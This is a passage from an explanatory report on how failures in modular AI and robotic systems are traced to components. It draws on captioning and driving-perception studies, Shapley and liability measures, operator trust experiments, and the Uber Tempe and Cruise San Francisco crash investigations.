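Such failures do have causes that people can find and repair, but accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the cause is a module. The status ribbon in Krishnan and Ting's drone app can display only the name of a layer, so it cannot show the correct cause when the fault lies in an agreement between two layers. Finding the missing condition also doesn't settle which module should have had it. XPENG's engineers could fix the failure either by making navigation turn the robot before it stops or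 by making the greeting module turn it before it speaks.

There may also be several people who could have supplied the condition. In 1995, an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified Rozo by that letter, but in the computer it stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists several explanations that would each account for this sequence:

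- The pilot didn't verify the new course.
- The computer gave no warning that the selected beacon wasn't the nearest one with that identifier.
- The airline hadn't trained its crews about duplicate identifiers.
- The company that supplied both the chart and the computer's database hadn't told airlines about the differences.
- No international standard covered such databases.

She thinks that choosing only one of these may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident.

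Sometimes no module performs a function that the task needs. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), AI agents rewrote a simulated household robot's software over 123 rounds. The robot's main task was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, and it never succeeded. One of its vision modules could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. Another accepted the full phrase "the top shelf" but marked an area covering several shelves. Depth measurements provided distances but not the meaning of "top".

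No module could interpret the word, so the agents tried to interpret it in the code between the modules. They wrote rules about edges and recesses until the code for finding shelves had 33 adjustable thresholds and about 3,000 lines. In the last 20 rounds, the robot still failed to find the top shelf in three of the four test scenes, usually because it chose the shelf below.

The first-bad-output rule would assign the failure to the code that finds shelves, which the agents kept repairing. Wang concludes that the robot needed a different kind of model, one that interprets the phrase and the image together. The agents eventually installed such models, but the robot never called them. This was one long run without a comparison system, so it can't show how common the problem is.

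### Modules that adapt to each other's errors

Engineers can repair a handoff failure by writing down the missing assumption. Learned modules can also depend on each other in ways nobody could have written down, because the dependence comes from training. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this "entanglement" and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

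Suppose a car's distance module always reports obstacles as 10% closer than they are, and developers train a braking module on those reports. The braking module learns to brake a little later than the reports suggest. If someone then corrects the distances, the car will brake too late, even though the distance module is now right and the braking module is working as it was trained to. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that this could lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any one module makes the whole system worse. They based the warning on experience and reported no experiment.

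Nushi and colleagues measured such effects in their photo-captioning system. They paid people to correct each module's output for 1,000 photographs, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and asked other people to judge the captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Object detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

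The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. When people corrected only the activities in the detector's list, such as "holding", the share of satisfactory captions fell to 57.1%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but some captions clearly got worse because the language model couldn't build sensible sentences from the corrected words and produced phrases like "A woman holding an office".

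Across the whole system, though, the gains nearly add up. The three separate corrections gained a total of 27.5 points, and correcting everything gained 29.1. Entanglement harmed individual captions but had little effect on the overall result.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found a clearer case in a later experiment, *Fixes That Fail*. They built a system that might be part of a self-driving car. One model estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras, and two other models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained the distance model in a different way, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on their chosen measure. They then retrained the detectors on the new estimates so they could adapt.

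Car detection still got slightly worse. With one type of detector, the score for locating cars in three dimensions fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The new distance model was more accurate on average, but Wu and colleagues think it hurt car detection because it was better at short range and worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

For pedestrians, the same type of detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6, even though the researchers counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the distances had become more accurate. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this apparently made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the more accurate distances raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2, which was still no better than the original combination's 34.4.

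Perfect distances would have raised all of these scores substantially. A replacement test could therefore correctly show that distance errors were causing missed cars, but a team that then made the distance model somewhat better could still make its own car perform worse.

Entanglement isn't inevitable. *ModularRSI* (2026) describes a method that improved a software agent's five modules separately and then adjusted them to work together. The resulting agent scored 52.4% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 44.2% when all the modules were changed at once with the same budget. The paper suggests that when more of the system can change, it is harder to tell which change helped. These modules were parts of a program around a language model and may be less prone to entanglement than networks trained on each other's outputs.

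### Dividing a failure between modules

If several modules contributed to a system's failures, it may be more accurate to give each a share of the responsibility than to choose one. For example, engineers could test a drone's grounding and tracking separately, using a simulator that can supply perfect results for either.

| Perfect modules | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60 |
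| Grounder | 65 |
| Tracker | 70 |
| Both | 95 |

Perfecting both modules gains 35 successful runs. Perfecting the grounder alone gains 5, and perfecting the tracker alone gains 10. The other 20 are gained only when both modules are perfect. If the two modules misfired independently, perfecting both would give about 76 successes. It actually gives 95, which suggests that the modules tend to misfire in the same runs, perhaps those with several similar cars in view.

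The order of repair determines which module seems to deserve credit for the 20. If the engineers perfect the grounder first, it gains 5 runs and the tracker then gains 30. If they start with the tracker, it gains 10 and the grounder then gains 25. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, average each module's gain over all possible orders:

Grounder: (5 + 25) / 2 = 15

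Tracker: (30 + 10) / 2 = 20

These shares add up to the full 35 runs. Each module's share is the gain it achieves alone plus half of the 20 runs that require both modules. Splitting those 20 runs equally is a convention and doesn't mean that the modules contributed equally to each failure. For example, if the grounder boxed the wrong car and the tracker would have lost the right one only at the very end, most people would blame the grounder more.

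The shares describe 100 runs, so they don't identify the cause of any particular failure. They can also mislead a team about what to repair. The tracker has the larger share, but a team with time to perfect only one module will gain at most 10 runs, not 20.

The method also needs a result for every combination of repaired modules. Two modules have four combinations. With three modules, Nushi and colleagues had eight, and would also have had to test each pair of corrections. Baidu's Apollo, with 18 machine-learning models, would have 262,144.

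### A measure for suppliers' contracts

*Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) proposes an easier-to-compute measure for single failures. The measure is meant for contracts between carmakers and their suppliers, who would use it to divide the costs when parts from several companies contribute to a failure.

The measure requires a specification for each component. "Repairing" a component means replacing it with its specification. The measure also requires failure to be defined as a range of outcomes, so that one can calculate the depth, which is how far into that range the system went.

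The calculation starts by finding every minimal set of components whose repair would have prevented the failure. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would have been enough. To limit the work, it considers only sets of up to *k* components. For each set that contains component *X*, let *K* be the other members. Then

share of *X* = ω × the average over all *K* of [depth with *K* repaired − depth with *K* and *X* repaired],

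where ω scales the shares so that they add up to 1. The last term is always zero, since repairing the whole set prevents the failure. A component's share therefore depends on how bad the failure would still have been if everything else in the set had worked.

One example is an automatic emergency brake. A speedometer measures the car's speed, a radar gives a number that rises as an obstacle gets closer, and a control unit multiplies the two and adds a constant to get the braking force. Both readings and the constant should be 10, so the correct force is 10 × 10 + 10 = 110. But both sensors read 10 too high and the control unit adds an extra 10, giving 20 × 20 + 20 = 420. The brakes can't tolerate a force of 250 or more.

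Repairing either the speedometer or the radar alone would reduce the force to 220. Repairing the control unit would reduce it only to 410. The formula assigns half of the liability to the speedometer and half to the radar. The control unit gets none, although it was faulty, because its repair isn't part of any minimal set of repairs that prevents the failure.

In a second version, no single repair prevents the failure, but repairing any two of the three faulty components does. The control unit now has three readings and uses the largest product of any two. All three should be 10, but the speedometer and the radar give 20 and a braking coefficient is 18. The force is again 420. The speedometer's share is based on the average amount by which the force exceeds the limit when only the other faulty component in each pair is repaired. With only the radar repaired, the force is 380, which is 130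 over the limit. With only the coefficient repaired, it is 420, which is 170 over. The average is 150. The same calculation gives 150 for the radar and 130 for the coefficient, so the three shares are about 35%, 35% and 30%.

Aryan and colleagues compared their measure with Shapley values on thousands of randomly generated systems with 5 to 14 components. With sets of up to three components, the two methods usually gave the same answer and differed substantially in at most about 7% of cases. In these simple mathematical systems, each output was a weighted sum of its inputs. Real vehicles may behave differently.

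The shares are only as accurate as the causal model, and they are sensitive to where the model sets the limit for failure. In the first braking example, suppose the brakes could tolerate any force below 415. The actual force of 420 would still be a failure, but repairing the control unit alone would prevent it. All three components would then have equal shares, so the control unit's liability would rise from zero to a third even though none of the faults had changed. A supplier would therefore have good reason to argue about the limit before signing a contract.

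The model must also predict what would have happened after repairs that nobody made. This is straightforward for one multiplication but much harder for a drone in flight, as with the replacement test. Aryan and colleagues assume that causes never run in a loop. But a drone's movements affect what it sees, which in turn affects its movements, so an investigator would have to model the flight moment by moment.

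Learned modules are also a problem because they have no full specification. The measure can handle a range of acceptable outputs, such as a speed within 1 meter per second of the true value, but someone has to define the range. Defining it would be feasible for the drone's estimate of a car's position but much harder for its interpretation of "the other one".

A component that meets its specification always gets a zero share of the liability. This seems fair to suppliers, but the measure therefore can't divide liability for a pure handoff failure. In Leveson's reactor, every component did what its specification required, so no set of repairs would have prevented the accident and every share would be zero. Aryan and colleagues leave the manufacturer's design flaws to future work.

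## Can an operator tell in time which module misfired?

Careful attribution can take minutes or hours, and an operator whose drone is following the wrong car has only seconds.

Krishnan and Ting propose the ribbon, which shows the operator a layer's name, but they haven't tested it with operators. The closest evidence comes from studies of people diagnosing stopped robots, pilots facing several alerts at once, and people working with several automated aids when one is unreliable. None tested a display that names the responsible module in an AI system like the drone, so they offer only indirect evidence about how well the ribbon would work.

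### Explaining why a robot stopped

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked people recruited online, most of them presumably with no robotics training, to work out why a simulated robot had stopped. The robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, such as the object being hidden from view or too far away to reach. Each participant had to identify the cause and suggest a solution for six failures without help, and then for twelve more, in most cases with a written explanation.

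The researchers compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation. The simplest gave only the action that had failed (the robot could not find the object). Another added the reason (the object was hidden from view). The other two were the same as these but added the robot's last successful action, such as scanning the objects in front of it.

The analysis covered 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each group. Explanations that gave a reason helped people identify the cause significantly more than explanations without one (p = 0.014) or no explanation (p = 0.0012). Das and colleagues report no significant benefit from naming the failed action without a reason. Mentioning the last successful action also helped, and they recommend combining it with the reason. The combination was especially valuable for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the scene. The evidence that explanations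 helped people choose a solution was weaker.

This suggests the ribbon may not help much, because a layer's name is more like the explanation without a reason. "Grounder" gives the operator about as much information as "could not find the object" gave the participants. The drone's notice of a lost target should be more useful because it includes a reason.

The experiment was also easier than an operator's job in several ways. Every failure had a single cause and stopped the robot, so there were no silent misfires. The reason in the explanation was the correct diagnosis, and participants only had to understand it. They also had plenty of time. The robot stood still after each failure, and the session took 20 to 40 minutes for 18 failures, or about one to two minutes each.

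In a second experiment, a neural network wrote the explanations for failures in a simulated office. The 41 people in this analysis identified causes about as well with the network's explanations as with the researchers' own. Ten versions of the network produced exactly the intended sentence 82% of the time on average, and participants saw explanations from the best one. The network could make plausible mistakes. For example, it had trouble telling an object that was too far away from one that was too close to other objects.

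Some participants may therefore have read wrong explanations, but the analysis doesn't separate those cases, so it can't show whether they were misled. They could easily have been, because someone who reads that the carton is too far away will move it closer, even if the real problem is a bottle next to it blocking the gripper. Software can act on a wrong diagnosis too, as a Cruise robotaxi did in 2023 when it misclassified a collision and pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

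### One bad sensor and many alerts

When several modules use the same input, one fault can set off many warnings while the system keeps moving. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes this happening in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

On both flights, a sensor on the left side of the plane gave a falsely high reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning of a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the left disagreed with those on the right, and each disagreement set off its own alert. After the pilots retracted the flaps, a program called MCAS responded to the same false reading by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots reversed the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could push the nose down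 again five seconds later.

Boeing expected pilots to recognize this as a "runaway stabilizer" and follow the procedure for it, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trimming by hand. The procedure doesn't require pilots to know why the stabilizer is moving. But the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, countered more than 20 of these movements over six minutes and didn't fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots, in March 2019, apparently did turn off the right system with the cutout switches, but that alone didn't get the plane back under control. It was already trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

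A different crew had flown the Lion Air plane on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight. He had learned which system to disable, which was enough to land safely, but not what had caused the problem. After landing, he reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for another system, but none of these identified the angle-of-attack sensor. The plane crashed on its next flight, with its two angle-of-attack sensors still disagreeing by about 20 degrees.

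Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate a bad sensor, so the pilots never faced the shaking column and the disagreement alerts at the same time. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions didn't adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. The researchers could make the same mistake in testing the drone's ribbon if they only showed operators a drone following the wrong car, which would be too easy a test. They would have to make the parser drop a word and then show the operator every preview, box and notice that results.

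The NTSB also compared the two accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which ice blocked the plane's airspeed probes. French investigators found that the crew couldn't quickly diagnose the blockage from the succession of failure messages or connect the messages with the right procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reported in 1996 that secondary warnings could make it hard for crews to identify the primary failure.

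The NTSB asked the FAA to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and prioritize them, and then to require such tools on airliners. It emphasized telling pilots which actions to take first. A display reading "left angle-of-attack sensor" would have identified the right component, but a pilot would still have had to work out that this sensor could make the stabilizer move. The drone's ribbon also shows only a layer and leaves the operator to work out what to do.

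### Which parts to keep trusting

After a misfire, the operator also has to decide which modules to keep relying on. Psychologists call trust component-specific when people lose trust only in the part that failed, and system-wide when their trust in the other parts changes too. They measure trust by asking people to rate it and by recording how often they use an automated aid or follow its advice.

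In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while performing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to form one overall estimate from their experience of both aids instead of judging each separately.

With only two gauges, one bad aid was half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a later experiment with four gauges that had similar results. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports an experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The bad aid still made people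 depend less on the seven good ones, more so when it gave false alarms than when it missed real problems.

Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 people imagined a trip in a rental car, and some read that the low-fuel light was faulty. People who read about a failure also lost trust in devices that hadn't failed, such as the landing gear or the brakes. Reading about the failure accounted for 37% of the variation in people's average trust in the first survey and 33% in the second. These averages include the faulty device, so they overstate how far distrust spread.

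The study closest to the drone app is Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*. Participants monitored two automated drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

People sometimes judge the parts of a system separately. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. The students could adjust the lights themselves or give the task to a voice assistant. The automation worked in every room for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room, and the assistant said which room had failed. Half of the students heard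 one voice for the whole house, and the others heard a different voice for each room.

| | One voice, first block | One voice, second block | Four voices, first block | Four voices, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living-room automation (0–100) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in the other three | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use of the living-room automation | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
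| Average use of the other three | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Students with four voices lost trust only in the living room. Students with one voice gained trust in the other rooms, the opposite of what happened in the gauge experiments. Lopez and colleagues still count this as system-wide trust, because the other rooms' performance hadn't changed. But they acknowledge that the students with one voice may have been correcting a rating of 46 out of 100, which was too low for automation that had never failed. If so, their trust ended up more accurate than that of the students with four voices.

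The difference in use between the two groups was not statistically significant, and overall the students reduced their use of only the living-room automation. In this slow, low-risk task, correctly naming the failed part seems to have been enough for people to adjust their use of that part alone.

Practice may also help. Lopez and colleagues point to experiments from the early 1990s in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant over several days and lost trust only in the subsystem that failed. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes research by Joseph Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot monitored four drones at a time, and in four of the six scenarios one drone made errors. The researchers found no significant loss of trust in the reliable drones. With so few pilots, they could have missed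 a small effect, and Lyons says others need to replicate the result.

Making the parts look different has been less successful. In one study that Lopez and colleagues review, giving drones different colors, sizes and wing shapes didn't stop distrust from spreading. In another study, feedback on each component's performance helped people tell the components apart, but one unreliable component still reduced trust in the others. Giving the fighter pilots' drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no detectable effect either. The ribbon labels each layer, but these results give little reason to expect that labels alone will confine an operator's distrust to the layer that misfired.

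Lopez and colleagues suggest that distrust spreads more when people are under time pressure or have several tasks. That would be a problem for drone operators, but the fighter pilots were also busy and still distinguished among their drones. Experience may matter more than workload, although no experiment here compared the two directly.

Operators are sometimes right to let distrust spread. In the gauge experiments, the researchers set each aid's reliability independently, so one aid's errors were no evidence about the others. But Krishnan and Ting's drones all run the same tracking software. If one drone switches from the red sedan to a similar car, the operator has good reason to watch the others more closely, especially if they are also following cars with look-alikes nearby. The same error would be a weaker reason to distrust the parser.

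### When the answer changes what to do

The operator first has to notice that something is wrong, which the test driver at Tempe did too late. With a drone, the right first action is then often to make it hover, whichever module misfired, and trying to identify the module first would only delay that.

This works because a drone can usually hover safely. An airliner has no equivalent, so its pilots have to disable one system while flying with the others. They need to know which one, but they may not need to know more. The captain on the earlier Lion Air flight needed to know that the automatic trim was misfiring, but he didn't need to trace the problem to the sensor until he had landed.

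Stopping can also depend on the part that has failed. A drone typically hovers by using its own position estimate. If that estimate is drifting, a drone told to hover will drift too, and the operator would do better to take manual control and fly by the video. The operator's immediate action in this case depends on the cause, but the ribbon would not help because it shows only the three AI layers, and the faulty estimate comes from the navigation system.

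Once the drone is hovering, the cause of the failure determines whether the operator should rephrase the command or tap another car, but a diagnosis helps only if it takes less time than it saves. Suppose that choosing the wrong remedy wastes six seconds and that the operator would guess right half the time, so guessing wastes three seconds on average. A perfect diagnosis that takes five seconds to read would then be worse than guessing, and a label that takes one second to read would be better only if it were right more than two-thirds of the time.

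The operator may also be able to avoid choosing between the parser and the grounder, because repeating the full command, checking the preview and then tapping the right car would correct a mistake by either one. This would take little extra effort in Krishnan and Ting's design, since the "something is wrong" option sends the operator back to the start anyway.

Selecting the right car again won't fix a tracker that keeps switching between two similar cars, and the operator could lose the car again a minute later. An operator who knew the tracker was the problem could wait until the cars separated, move the drone to get a better view, or give up on automatic following. Knowing which module failed is therefore more useful after the second failure than after the first, and by then the operator has also seen more evidence.

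The cause can also determine how many drones to stop. If the operator sends four drones after the red sedan and the parser drops the word "red", all four have the wrong instruction. If one drone's tracker switches cars, the other three may still be following the right one. The single tap that makes every drone hover is safe in both cases, but in the second the operator could lose a car that three drones still had in view.

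## What have accident investigations been able to establish?

Investigators of self-driving car crashes have had months to work, stored data, and help from the engineers who built the software, so they should be as well placed as anyone to identify the module that failed.

Three American accidents bear on whether investigators can trace a failure to one module. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and a Tesla drove into a house in Katy, Texas, in 2026. In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators reconstructed the software's decisions to within a fraction of a second, but they did not blame either accident on a single module.

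### The last 5.6 seconds at Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometers per hour), and she was crossing from its left. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency.

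The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software handled objects on the road. The perception module combined data from a lidar (a laser scanner), radars and cameras, and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The prediction module then assigned the object a goal, such as following its lane, and used that goal and the object's earlier positions to predict where it might go. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed course or braked.

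Two of the rules turned out to be important. When the perception module changed an object's classification, the prediction module stopped using the object's earlier positions. The software also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

The NTSB used data and a playback from Uber to reconstruct what the software did before the impact.

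| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later ones) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
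| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar treated her as a new object, and the software no longer had a speed for her. Each new classification then erased the positions that would have shown her moving sideways. Whenever a classification lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a bicycle normally would. The prediction module never had the whole sequence of detections, which shows a person walking across the road.

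The car slowed from about 45 to 43 miles per hour before the software recognized an emergency, because its planned route included a right turn at the next intersection. An investigator with only the speed record might have concluded that the car had begun to react to the pedestrian.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or increasing the braking more abruptly than a set limit. It then held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

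The car traveled about 19 meters during that second. It did not alert the operator when the second began, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash. By the end of that second, the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision. The rules did not permit hard braking just to make an impact less severe, so the car only sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

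### Perception, prediction or planning?

The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its modules kept passing each other outputs that looked valid, so any errors they made raised no alert.

Perception never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its first classification, 5.6 seconds before impact, was already wrong. An investigator looking for the earliest wrong output would therefore blame perception. But the wrong label didn't have to lead to her death. The prediction module discarded her earlier positions when her classification changed. If it had kept them, it might have detected that she was moving toward the car's lane, whatever the label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changes.

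The NTSB's explanation of the perception error leaves unclear whether the absence of a crosswalk affected how the software recognized the pedestrian or only how it predicted her path. According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she wasn't at a crosswalk, and the design didn't consider jaywalkers. But the crosswalk rule described elsewhere in the same document concerns goals, which are part of prediction. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

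Another reason the planner's emergency rules are hard to assess is that two of them blocked hard braking. Without the one-second delay, the software still wouldn't have braked hard, because the collision was already unavoidable within its limits. If the rules had allowed hard braking to reduce the impact but kept the delay, braking would have started only 0.2 seconds before the collision. In a replacement test that corrected one rule at a time, neither would appear to matter much.

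Changing both rules would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to a little over 30, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds that assumes the brakes responded instantly. The reduction is modest because the software also limited how abruptly braking could increase. After the crash, Uber removed the programmed delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on abruptness from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed.

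Uber also ran a newer version of its software, from September 2018, on the sensor data from the crash. The company told the NTSB that this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was about 88 meters away, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

This resembles a replacement test, but many parts of the software changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The new version seems to have succeeded mainly because it recognized her early. In that case the emergency rules would never have applied, and keeping her earlier positions after a reclassification might not have mattered either. Recognition probably improved because of a change in perception, perhaps in how the software combined data from its sensors. The NTSB mentions such a change but doesn't describe it in detail.

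### The cause that the NTSB named

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal cell phone distracted her throughout the trip. The statement doesn't name any module. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before the crash, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

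The contributing factors concern Uber's management:

- Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- It didn't supervise its operators effectively. It could have reviewed recordings of their behavior but rarely did.
- It had no adequate way to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

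Uber had also decided to use one operator per car instead of two. Its software switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two companies' systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not choose between two sets of braking commands. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. A search for a malfunctioning module would not have found this problem, because it came from a decision about how to combine two systems.

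In its findings, the NTSB treated the software's limitations as a risk that Uber should have managed. Because Uber was testing an unfinished system and expected it to fail sometimes, the NTSB asked what would protect people when it did. Only one of its six recommendations was for Uber, which it told to finish setting up a safety management system. In the other five, it asked regulators to review companies' safety plans before or during testing. It recommended no changes to the software, although Uber had already made several by then.

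Naming the operator first is open to criticism, because she can look like what Ryan and colleagues call a liability sink, especially since the software gave her no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. But the evidence that she wasn't watching the road is direct, and the NTSB also explained why Uber should have expected an operator in her position to stop paying attention. The order of the causes still depends on whether one takes the software or the operator as given, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death even with that software, and better software could have prevented it even with that operator.

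### San Francisco: a pedestrian under the car

On October 2, 2023, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the path of a Nissan, whose driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove forward about 20 feet (6 meters) with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

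Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the published version of its report omits confidential details about the software. The report is still one of the most detailed public accounts of how several modules contributed to an accident.

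The car tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that they would collide, and it kept driving at about 18 miles per hour. Within a second after the Nissan hit her, the car began to lose track of her. It last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before hitting her. Just after that, it began braking and steering because it had detected something in the space ahead.

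When the car hit her, its collision detection system used the latest information on the positions of nearby objects to locate the impact. The lidars it relied on could detect little more than one raised leg, so her recorded position was wrong, and the system classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For this apparently less serious side impact, the car instead tried to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. It was already in that lane, so it should have had no reason to move. But the edge of the lane was mislabeled on the map, so the software didn't accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

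| Error | Part of the system | Exponent's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane | Prediction and planning | Contributed to the collision with her |
| It classified her only intermittently after the Nissan hit her | Perception | Had no effect on the later movement |
| It had the wrong position for her | Perception | Contributed to the later movement |
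| It classified the impact as a side impact | Collision detection | Root cause of the later movement |
| It had the edge of the outermost lane mislabeled | Map | Contributed to the later movement |

Exponent writes that it's "not possible to assign a single root cause to this incident" because of the complex interactions involved. It names a root cause only for the later movement, a much narrower event. It also found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

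The finding that intermittent classification had no effect on the later movement is especially useful, because an investigator who saw the pedestrian's label appearing and disappearing might easily have blamed it. After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so a correct label wouldn't have changed its response. Exponent couldn't have ruled out the classification error from the sequence of outputs alone. It also needed to know what the next module did with the information.

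The distinction between a root cause and a contributing factor is less convincing. If the car had had the pedestrian's true position, it would probably have recognized a frontal impact and stayed where it was. It should also have stayed if collision detection had identified a frontal impact despite the wrong position, or if the map had been right. In a replacement test, any one of these three corrections would probably prevent the dragging.

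Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error, which would then be the mislabeled edge in the map, because it existed before the car set out. That would be an odd explanation for why a car drove off with a person underneath it. Exponent's choice of the collision detection system seems more sensible because that system determined the car's response to the crash. But this choice depends on a judgment about what the system was responsible for, which the sequence of events alone doesn't establish.

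### A wheel sensor that hadn't failed

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of another wrong diagnosis. Its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and after 5.8 seconds the software detected the mismatch and began to stop the car. The Autopian, a car website, quotes Quinn Emanuel's explanation that a diagnostic had indicated "a failed wheel speed sensor". But the sensor was working, and the wheel was moving differently because it was on the pedestrian's leg.

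The automatic label therefore blamed the wrong component. A technician who trusted it might have replaced a working sensor and learned nothing about the accident. The car's response to the diagnosis was still correct, because without that response the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 meters) in search of a place to stop.

By the next day, people at Cruise appear to have understood what had happened. Luu's published notes on Quinn Emanuel's report list this explanation under a noon meeting. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive reportedly said in another meeting soon afterwards that it was good that the car had stopped when it detected interference with its tire. The wheel-speed data were useful, but people had to combine them with other evidence to interpret them correctly.

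### One component in the recall

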